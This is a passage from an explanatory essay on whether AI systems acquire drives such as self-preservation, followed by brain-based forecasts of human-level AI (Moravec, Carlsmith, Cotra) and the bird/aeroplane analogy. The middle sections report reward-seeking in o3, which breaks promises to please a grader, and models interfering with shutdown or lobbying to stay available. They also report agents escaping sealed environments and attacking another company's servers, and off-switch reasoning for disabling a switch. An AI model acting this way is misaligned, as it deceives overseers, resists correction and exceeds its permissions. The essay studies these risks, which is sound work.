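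Russell and LeCun agreed on more than their tone suggests. Russell did not claim that machines would come to love power, and he said his robot had no built-in survival instinct. LeCun did not dispute Russell's calculation, and his safeguard terms would be unnecessary if it were wrong. Both therefore accepted that a capable machine with a bare goal may protect itself unless its designers prevent it. They disagreed about how hard that is and how far we can count on designers to do it. This position retreats considerably from the article, which had argued that machines would have no survival instinct because they did not evolve by natural selection.

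Russell has worked on one way to prevent it, which is to leave the robot unsure what people want. He and three colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the person wants coffee, worth 1, and a 20 per cent chance that coffee would be a nuisance, worth −1. It can disable its off switch and fetch the coffee regardless, or leave the switch working so that the person can stop it:

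disable the switch: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −1) = 0.6

leave it working: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8

The robot now has a reason of its own to keep the switch, because it can learn from the person's decision. But the advantage shrinks as the robot grows more certain, and it depends on the person choosing well. If the person makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time, leaving the switch working has an expected value of only (0.8 × 0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.3 × −1) = 0.5, and the robot does better by disabling it.

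### What should the judge compute?

Byrnes accepts Hawkins's claim that goals and intelligence are separate, but objects that a useful machine needs both. Hawkins makes the same point when he remarks that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying around in the sunlight.

Hawkins illustrates the division of labour with an imaginary conversation. The old brain says it is hungry, and the neocortex calmly answers that there is food along a river and across a field where tigers live. At the word "tiger", the old brain releases stress hormones, and the neocortex drops the plan to cross the field. Byrnes turns this into an engineering diagram in which a learned planner proposes ideas and a judge, which does the job of the brain's steering subsystem, scores them.

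The difficulty is deciding what the judge should compute. If it understood the world well enough to assess a plan for a Mars colony, it would be another intelligent machine and would need motives of its own. Byrnes therefore assumes a fairly simple program. But a simple program does not know what a lubricant is, and a robot on Mars may spend all day looking for one. Byrnes's solution is for value to spread backwards:

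1. The judge scores the idea of a finished colony as good.
2. The planner works out that the colony needs a machine to make oxygen. The judge stores the planner's pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" as good, without knowing what the pattern means.
3. The machine needs a gear and the gear needs a lubricant, so these patterns become good in turn.

Byrnes thinks the brain does something like this, and the later steps resemble temporal-difference learning, which passes value from juice to a tone and then from the tone to a light. Nobody knows how to write the first step, because "a good Mars colony" is not as easy to detect as juice.

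The judge's rule may also misstate what people want, a problem researchers call outer misalignment. In Byrnes's example, lawyers insist that the AI running a company should care only about the share price. The AI makes sound business decisions for a year or two while learning how to hack into the stock exchange and set the price to infinity.

In inner misalignment, the rule may be fine, but the values stored along the way drift apart from it. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book describes, with strong approval, how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. People do this whenever they use contraception or turn down a second dessert. If a neocortex can work against the drives that evolution gave it, an artificial one might work against the drives that engineers give it. Hawkins could answer that people only ever set one drive against another, such as the wish to be healthy against the wish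 for sugar. Even if that is so, the drive the engineers preferred could still lose.

Hawkins compares safeguards to a car that brakes by itself. Byrnes similarly replies that the car is not looking for a way around its brakes. He argues that a module that stops an AI from copying its own code would be a simple program trying to restrain a clever planner, and would last only if the planner's motives favoured keeping it.

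When a reader suggested that the judge could be a trained neural network, Byrnes agreed but asked what examples anyone would train it on. A more radical option is to leave out the judge and build only the map, which would predict and answer questions but pursue nothing. Hawkins's argument is strongest for such a system, and Byrnes was once enthusiastic about the idea. He came to doubt that it could solve hard problems, because it would have to choose what to think about next and when to give up on a dead end. He thinks people learn to do this through reward. He also expects customers to want robots that act. The history of language models supports him on this point at least, since companies began with systems that only predicted text and soon added training with rewards.

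Byrnes mainly worries about machines that do not exist yet. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), he still holds that the learning algorithm behind human intelligence is more powerful than a language model. But we can already use language models to test the assumption that machines end up with the goals their designers intended.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning strengthens any tendency that gets a high score from the grader, the network or program that assigns the reward. Like natural selection, it does this even when nobody intended the tendency. One tendency that should help in almost any task is working out what the grader rewards.

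Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, set out to measure this. The difficulty is that a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically whenever users and grader want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs about who wants what:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one harmless programming style and the users prefer another. A language model expanded this into thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and company memos.
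2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used a given style.

Suppose the copy taught that the grader likes single quotation marks uses them in 70 per cent of its programs, and the copy taught that the users like them uses them in 40 per cent. The gap in the grader's favour is 30 points. A model that followed neither party's preference would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users' preference more than the grader's would have a negative gap. The documents had to describe both parties because, in earlier attempts, models that learned only one party's preference tended to apply it to the others too.

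The team tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to authority.

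A further experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
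|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a simpler case, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model chose an even number.

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. A model can cheat without caring about the grader, since it could learn one trick and apply it blindly. But on short programming tasks the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model, gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the other, Kimi K2.5. The documents had not mentioned the tricks these models used.

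The evidence is limited because it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the rise during training was small or uncertain. The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

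Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Zador and LeCun's claim that machine intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". OpenAI's developers did not intend to make a model that breaks promises to please a grader. The tendency grew during training, and it comes close to being a drive of the model's own. It isn't a survival instinct, though. The model would resemble the coffee robot only if it sought approval in order to protect something else, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish such a model from one that values approval for its own sake.

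### Do trained models try to stay switched on?

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested language models directly for self-preservation by giving them tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Some of the models interfered with the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that they did so at rates of up to 97 per cent, even when explicitly told not to.

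Russell's argument predicts this behaviour, since a model that is switched off cannot finish its task. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) also argues that self-preserving behaviour can be a side effect of pursuing a goal competently, and that none of these tests demonstrates a survival drive like an animal's. Palisade's researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming contributes to this behaviour. Training on human feedback may also matter. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites 2023 questionnaires in which models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, but cautions that choosing to keep running does not demonstrate a motive.

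The models may only be imitating people. Human writing is full of characters who plead for their lives, so pleading is a likely continuation of a story in which someone threatens to switch off an AI. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and attributed this to how common such writing is.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) gives evidence that text can produce this behaviour. The researchers trained models on short examples in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 longer scenarios about shutdown and replacement. The examples with the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing had the strongest effect. In one scenario, a user who was moving to a new system kept asking for a short note about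 an incident. The model neither refused nor lied, but it used the note to recommend keeping itself available during the move.

Even if imitation is the cause, the behaviour can do harm, because a script that a model has disabled stays disabled whatever the reason. But the cause affects what we should expect next. If the model is imitating its training text, the behaviour ought to vary with the wording of the prompt and respond to changes in that text. If the model has an instrumental goal, the behaviour ought to appear wherever staying on helps with the task, and to become more effective as models get better at planning. The existing tests do little to distinguish between these explanations.

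They are also contrived. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined a 2025 study in which 16 models faced an acute crisis, such as imminent replacement. The only way to protect the model's goal was to do something harmful, so a model that did so may just have been solving the problem it was given. Some models reasoned about what was good for their organisation rather than for themselves, and others may have been playing a role. The researchers who ran the study thought the artificial setting might equally have led them to underestimate the behaviour. The review judged self-preservation "weakly plausible" and noted that neither of the two studies it assessed had tested for subtler forms of it, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources.

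Newer tests are designed to do better. *Existential Indifference* describes one in which a model judges a software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the system that would replace it. If the model dwells on the drawbacks of switching only when it is the one being replaced, a sincere opinion about the upgrade can't explain the difference. *SurvAIval* (2026) distinguishes open objections from delay, concealment and direct interference with the shutdown, and separately records whether the shutdown still goes ahead. These distinctions matter because an agent that argues and then complies is much less of a problem than one that agrees and secretly copies itself.

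### Proposals to build drives in

If machines can acquire drives that nobody chose, designers may do better to choose some on purpose. LeCun has developed his safeguard terms into a proposal for doing this. In his design, the system uses a model of the world to predict the results of each possible plan. It adds up a penalty for falling short on the task and a penalty for breaking each of several built-in guardrail objectives, then carries out the plan with the lowest total. Suppose the quickest way to the coffee machine has a task penalty of 1 but would run into a toddler, which adds a guardrail penalty of 100. The system would instead take a detour with a total penalty of 2. LeCun compares the guardrail objectives to animal instincts.

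The design has an advantage over training a model to behave well and hoping that it continues to do so, because the guardrails apply to every plan when the system is choosing what to do. But something still has to calculate the cost. A guardrail against hitting people needs only a good detector of people. LeCun has also proposed guardrails for empathy and for submission to humans, and the designers would need to answer Byrnes's question about the judge for those.

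In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make deep learning possible, argued that people will not be able to keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves by dominating them, and should instead give them "maternal instincts". He reasoned that a baby and its mother are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

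Research on mice offers some encouragement for building a caring instinct into machines. Catherine Dulac's group found that activating certain cells in the hypothalamus could make males groom pups that they would otherwise attack, so part of the instinct to care for young depends on a small, specific circuit. But such circuits rely on crude cues. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's gape and calls trigger the feeding response. A machine with an equally crude instinct might care for whatever looked or sounded most like a person in need. A mother's care also differs from obedience, since she won't let her toddler play with a knife. Byrnes takes seriously the broader idea of giving machines human-like social instincts, with less jealousy and more sympathy, but says that nobody knows how to write the code.

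*AGI Needs Hunger* calls current AI systems "fundamentally unmotivated" and argues that human-level AI will require an internal need for energy, like an animal's hunger. *Existential Indifference* recommends the opposite, a machine designed to have no interest in its own survival. Russell's example of a robot sent to fetch coffee favours the second approach on this point. The robot already has a reason to recharge, because it needs power to fetch the coffee. If it also valued energy for its own sake, it would have a reason to resist being switched off even after delivering the coffee.

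Zador's *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) opens with an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents were working on a cybersecurity test in supposedly sealed environments. They broke out and began to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined a days-long attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went back to work when another agent urged it on. A few quit, and almost none tried to alert a human.

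Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. By his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. In 2019, he and LeCun found it reassuring that AI lacks animal instincts. He now sees that lack as part of the problem, because he thinks the final round of training that makes a language model helpful and harmless is a veneer that comes off easily. He wants AI to copy the brain, where a few drives keep durable control over a much larger system for thinking.

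Hunger returns every day, and nobody can argue a person out of it. Yet hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause, so something the rest of the brain has learned to value can override even this drive. They still can't remove the hunger, because the neocortex can't rewire the hypothalamus at will. An AI agent that can edit its own code, or train its successor, might be able to remove a built-in drive.

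## Can the brain tell us when human-level AI will arrive?

The drives of very capable machines are a more urgent problem if such machines are coming soon. For decades, forecasters have used the brain to estimate when they will arrive. They estimate how much computation the brain performs, project how much computation people will be able to afford each year, and look for the year when a machine can match the brain. They measure computation in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) and a computer's speed in FLOPs per second.

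This method uses the brain only to estimate how much computation human-level AI will need. The forecaster assumes that the machine will need an amount comparable to the brain's, but the machine doesn't need columns, six layers or anything else from the neocortex.

### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecast. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job seemed close to that of a robot's vision program. As Moravec (1998) explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, about a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each report:

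1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13.

Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 instructions a second before 2010. He allowed forty years from 1988 for humanlike performance in a $10,000 personal computer, according to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). People often mistake the first forecast, which was about hardware, for a prediction of human-level AI in 2010. The mistake is easy to make because he thought a lack of computing power was the main thing holding AI back.

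The hardware for human-level AI arrived before the software. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec noted that several supercomputers could already do more than 10^13 operations a second. Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, but nobody had a humanlike program to run on it.

His account also shows how much such forecasts depend on money. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could provide enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was 20 years, and by 1988 it was 40 years for a personal computer. The price of computation kept falling, but nobody paid for an Apollo-scale effort, and AI researchers went on using machines that did about a million instructions a second.

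### How much computation is enough?

Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, took up the method again in 2020. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, estimated the brain's computation after consulting more than 30 experts, including Zador and Marblestone. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) relies mainly on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 FLOPs to model the effect of each signal that crosses a synapse:

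low estimate: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOPs per second

high estimate: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOPs per second

Artificial networks that predict the retina's output use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOPs per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. This is partly because a real retina adapts to changing light and anticipates where a moving object will be, besides detecting edges and movement. Scaling these networks up to the whole brain gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOPs per second, but Carlsmith considered this weak evidence, since the networks may use far more computation than the task needs.

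Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPs per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. An amount that is enough may still be more than the minimum. In a summary of the study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares the brain to the only bridge across a river. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough for a bridge, but a better engineer might use fewer.

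In 2020 the fastest supercomputer performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOPs per second, 400 times Carlsmith's best guess. If that guess is right, the hardware to run a human-level program already existed, and only the program was missing.

### The cost of training

In machine learning, training produces the program and takes far more computation than running it. One of Carlsmith's examples is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. Moravec's calculations did not include the computation needed for training.

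Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to include it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is close to, but not the same as, human-level AI, since a machine might transform the economy without being able to do everything a person can.

Cotra put most weight on a network about the size of a brain, trained by the methods of 2020. It would use 10^16 FLOPs for each second of experience, ten times her central figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 weights. The cost of training it depends heavily on the horizon, which is roughly how much experience the network needs before it can tell whether it did well. A network that guesses the next word finds out almost immediately, while one that runs a business may have to wait a year. Suppose, for simplicity,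 that training needs one example per weight:

training cost = 10^16 × horizon in seconds × 3 × 10^14

Training would take 3 × 10^30 FLOPs with a horizon of one second, about 10^34 with a horizon of one hour, and about 10^38 with a horizon of one year. Cotra used a more complicated rule for the number of examples, but her central estimates cover much the same range, from about 10^31 to 10^38.

She compared this with three other biological anchors, or reference points. One is the computation that a brain performs as a child grows up. Another is all the computation in animal brains since neurons first evolved. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at a time and 10^4 FLOPs per second in each:

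10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPs per second = 10^41 FLOPs

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized network's running cost but gives it only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra then gave each anchor a probability of being the best guide:

| Anchor | Rough training cost in FLOPs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
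| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

These estimates all assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra combined them with projections of cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, and arrived at a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and nearly 80 per cent by 2100.

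### Crossing the lifetime anchor

The human lifetime is the easiest anchor to check because the largest AI systems have already passed it. Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOPs per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOPs

OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOPs to train in 2020, a tenth of a lifetime. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the growth in computation for the largest training runs as 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the figure for 2026 is:

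10^23 × 3.6^6 ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOPs

That is about 200 human lifetimes. The trend passed 10^24 FLOPs in 2022, when Google announced PaLM, a language model that took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs to train. PaLM was strong for its time but nowhere near human level.

This refutes the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, the idea that any system given as much computation as a growing brain becomes as capable as an adult. Cotra did not hold that view. She thought a machine would probably need about 1,000 times more computation than a person, so the table gives 10^27 rather than 10^24. One reason was that babies may be born with useful assumptions about faces, objects and language, which a network has to learn or its designers have to supply. Another was that machines already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes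 to read.

She also had an economic argument. If 10^24 FLOPs were enough, many companies could have afforded to train a transformative model in 2020, and the profits would have been enormous. Since none had, she lowered the probability that so little compute would be enough.

The largest training runs have passed the estimate for a lifetime of brain computation, but this doesn't show which assumption behind the simple version of the argument was wrong. Networks may learn less from each operation than brains do, or evolution may have built in much of what a brain would otherwise have to learn. The estimate of the brain's computation could also be too low. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10^17 FLOPs per second, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOPs, which the largest training runs would have reached only in about 2025.

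GPT-3 also shows why total computation is a limited basis for comparison. It was trained on 100 lifetimes of reading with only a tenth of a lifetime's computation, so it used about a thousandth as much computation per second of experience as a brain does. A language model could use the same number of FLOPs as a child but spread them over far more experience.

### Is the comparison meaningful at all?

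Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks this difference invalidates the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) makes the case through an imaginary conversation with Moravec and later forecasters. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

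Neurons are much slower than chips. Few can fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain can recognise a face in a fraction of a second only if the task takes no more than about 100 steps in a row. It makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in a row each second, and some jobs that require a vast parallel system at the brain's speed take little computation on a fast serial one. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that a human-level machine could use less computation than a brain. How much it will need depends on how well its builders understand intelligence, and nobody has charted progress in that understanding.

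Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra's figures are useful mainly as a soft upper bound. If training a brain-sized network would work, then by the time someone can afford to do it, they will either do it or have found a cheaper way, which need not resemble the brain. Karnofsky added in the comments that a large difference between two processes does not refute the guess that one will need no more computation than the other. Karnofsky titled another post on the subject *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

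He also said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and reached roughly insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power. He thinks computation comes much closer than power to meeting conditions like these. His argument answers the 20-watt comparison well, but it depends as much on how AI systems have behaved as on anything about the brain.

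The bound also assumes that training a brain-sized network would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not, and expected the GPT design to level off not far beyond GPT-3. That part of his case has held up worst, since models have kept improving with more computation, though nobody has yet trained one with anything like 10^31 FLOPs. Evolution's 10^41 FLOPs is a less secure upper limit than it looks. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating an environment for the animals to live in. Cotra counted only the computation for their brains.

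Both sides thought a route needing less computation might come first, so there would have been little to argue about if everyone had treated 2052 as an upper limit. But Cotra called her probabilities a rough central estimate, reasoning that practical obstacles, such as a shortage of training data, could cancel out the advantage of such routes. In 2025 Yudkowsky complained in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's thinking had centred on her 30-year median and that mistaken beliefs of this kind had controlled funding. The complaint has some merit, because a funder who expects AI in thirty years has less reason to hurry than one who thinks it will take thirty years at most.

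### Which assumptions held?

By 2026, much of the forecast could be checked. Alexander concludes that Cotra was right, despite critics' doubts, that progress would come mainly from more computation, that it would be fairly smooth, and that no new approach would replace deep learning. Her projections of spending and chip prices were also close, so she had predicted the boom in data centres years in advance.

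Her largest error was about algorithms. Better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with less computation, and Cotra expected this efficiency to grow by about 30 per cent a year. It grew by about 200 per cent, which means that it tripled every year. Multiplying the growth in efficiency by the growth in real computation gives the growth in effective computation:

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Actual |
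|---|---|---|
| Real computation | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecast for real computation follows from the other two. It was too low partly because Cotra did not account for companies training their models for longer. Over five years, effective computation would grow 600-fold at the predicted rate and 140,000-fold at the actual rate.

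Cotra admitted spending less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not practise on that task directly. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. AlexNet's task had become easy, so most of the big improvements had already been made. At the frontier, the computation needed was halving about every eight months.

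Cotra's table measures compute in terms of 2020 algorithms. On that basis, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^23 × 10.7^6, or 1.5 × 10^29 FLOPs. That is 150 times her figure for the lifetime anchor, so the anchor looks doubtful even after her allowance for the inefficiency of machines. It is still about 70 times less than the figure for the brain-sized network that needs the least compute, but that gap would close in under two years at the same growth rate.

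John Crox had already corrected the growth rates in 2025, using data from the research group Epoch AI. He put them into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. The new rates moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches what many people in the field now expect. That agreement is weak confirmation, though, because the predicted event has not happened and many of those people have watched the same trends.

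Alexander also argues that the short horizon has been ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds. This conclusion seems premature, because Cotra's horizon is about how soon training can provide useful feedback, not how long the finished model can work. By late 2026, models often completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, even though much of their training consisted of predicting the next token. This is some evidence that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones, a possibility Cotra raised.

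Better treatment of uncertainty would have helped Cotra's forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, pointed out that she should have used ranges, rather than single values, for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those in typical forecasts today.

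### How much did the brain contribute?

Alexander could check the parts of the forecast about spending, chip prices and algorithms, which concern the AI industry rather than the brain. Nobody will be able to check the biological part, which is the amount of computation a human-level machine needs, until someone builds one.

Even then, a correct date would be weak evidence that the biology was right, because fast growth makes large errors about the brain matter little. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a mistake by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about three years:

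10.7^2.9 ≈ 1,000

At the growth rate Cotra expected, it would move the date by more than five years. Carlsmith's main range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, which equals about four years of growth at the actual rate, so even vague knowledge of the brain can give a fairly precise date. That precision would disappear if growth slowed, which it must eventually do because spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy forever.

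A successful forecast would show that the brain was a reasonable guide to how much computing power human-level AI needed, whatever its architecture. It would not support Hawkins's plan to copy the neocortex. So far, most of the computing power has gone into transformers, whose designers took very little from neuroscience.

The genome anchor requires a network with only 750 million weights that does 10^16 FLOPs per second, or about 13 million per weight. Ordinary networks do between 1 and 100 FLOPs per weight each time they process an input. Cotra doubted that researchers could build such a network quickly, because they would have to learn how genes specify a brain or find an equally compact method. But it would need about 400,000 times fewer training examples than a brain-sized network with the same long horizon. At the recent rate of growth, that reduction is equivalent to between five and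 six years.

A discovery about how the brain learns could therefore make human-level AI arrive sooner without changing any estimate of how much computation the brain does. In Cotra's model, it would count as progress in algorithms, the least accurate part of the forecast.

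## If a machine lacks a feature of the brain, does that limit what it can do?

Forecasts based on the brain assume that a machine with enough computation and good enough algorithms will reach human level. Many people doubt this because today's machines lack something that brains have, such as a body, emotions or the ability to keep learning. Their arguments share a form:

1. Brains have feature X.
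2. In brains, ability Y depends on X.
3. This machine lacks X.
4. Therefore this machine cannot do Y.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true, because the second premise is only about brains. A bird with clipped wing feathers can't fly properly, so its flight depends on feathers, but an aeroplane flies without any. The argument needs the stronger premise that nothing can do Y without X, which nobody can establish by studying brains alone.

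The stronger premise can fail in two ways. Another mechanism may do the job that X does in the brain, as when crows make tools without a six-layered neocortex. Or Y may not require that job. A grandmaster needs sleep to keep playing well, but Deep Blue did not. The third premise could also become false if engineers add X.

### Aeroplanes and birds

A common reply to such arguments is that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) quotes a version from a leading AI textbook, which simplifies the history by crediting artificial flight to the Wright brothers and others who stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

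Close copying did go badly. In the nineteenth century the French engineer Clément Ader modelled his flying machines on bats, and Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) describes the result as largely uncontrollable. But the Wrights watched birds carefully. In a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, Wilbur Wright (1900) explained that a buzzard tipped by a gust twists one wing tip up and the other down to roll back to level. He planned to build a glider that did the same. In his notes from later that year, *Observations on Soaring*, he wrote that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, had more trouble balancing in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level.

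It is unclear whether Wilbur Wright got the idea of twisting the wings from birds. He had already tried it on a kite when he wrote to Chanute. According to Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, he found a practical way to do it while idly twisting a cardboard box in the brothers' bicycle shop. Orville later said he could think of nothing original that they had learned from birds. He compared it to learning magic from a magician, whose movements make sense only to someone who already knows the trick. Wilbur's letter is better evidence of what the brothers thought at the time, but it doesn't settle whether the idea came before they learned from birds. The birds may have confirmed for the Wrights that their method was a good one, as dopamine recordings did for temporal-difference learning.

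The Wrights kept their aeroplane level as a buzzard does, by making one wing lift more than the other. Twisting the wings turned out to be only one way to do this. In 1904 the French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie worried that twisting would weaken the wings, so he kept them rigid and added small movable surfaces, now called ailerons. Aeroplanes still balance and turn by uneven lift (Smithsonian Magazine, 2020).

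The analogy also depends on what we count as flying. Dileep George, who co-founded Numenta with Hawkins, warned in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017) that a researcher who ignores birds may choose a poor definition of flight and end up with a catapult. Fixed-wing aircraft still hover and manoeuvre less well than flying animals and small flapping-wing drones, according to *Biological Engineering* (2025). Helicopters, however, hover without flapping. Whether an aeroplane lacks a feature it needs depends on the task, such as crossing an ocean or landing on a twig.

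### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the same analogy against people who expected AI progress to be slow. He imagined a debate in the late 1800s. An optimist predicts that people will fly soon after engines produce as much power for their weight as bird muscle. A pessimist expects it to take longer, because birds can soar for long distances without flapping, steer without crashing and grow new feathers, and nobody knows how to build a machine that does these things. The pessimist's prediction is wrong, even though the claims about birds are true.

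Before he had data, Kokotajlo guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines was what mattered for powered flight. He then hired an assistant to collect figures for early engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He thinks the Wrights' insights determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. Building aircraft did not require fully understanding birds. The National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* describes zoologists who still found bird flight elusive long after air travel had become routine.

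His main argument is that evolution would have produced a brain that looks as complicated and efficient as ours whether or not a simpler design would work. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough for human-level intelligence. Evolution would still not have built it, because it would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. Evolution also could not easily provide ten times the experience, since a longer childhood means more risk from predators. It would instead pack a small brain with instincts and special circuits, which it could find by trial and error over millions of individuals.

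Invented numbers show how little the brain's complexity then tells us. Suppose we start with even odds that a large, simple network is enough. If it is enough, there is a 95 per cent chance that evolution would still produce a brain full of features we can't copy. If it isn't, the chance is 99 per cent. After we look at the brain, the odds are:

0.95 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.96 to 1

The probability that the simple network is enough falls only from 50 to 49 per cent. Listing more mysterious features of the brain barely changes this probability if evolution would have produced them whether or not the simple network is enough.

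Kokotajlo says that anyone who argues from a missing feature has to show both that transformative AI probably needs the feature and that engineers won't work out how to provide it soon after they have enough computing power. He does not conclude that all such arguments fail.

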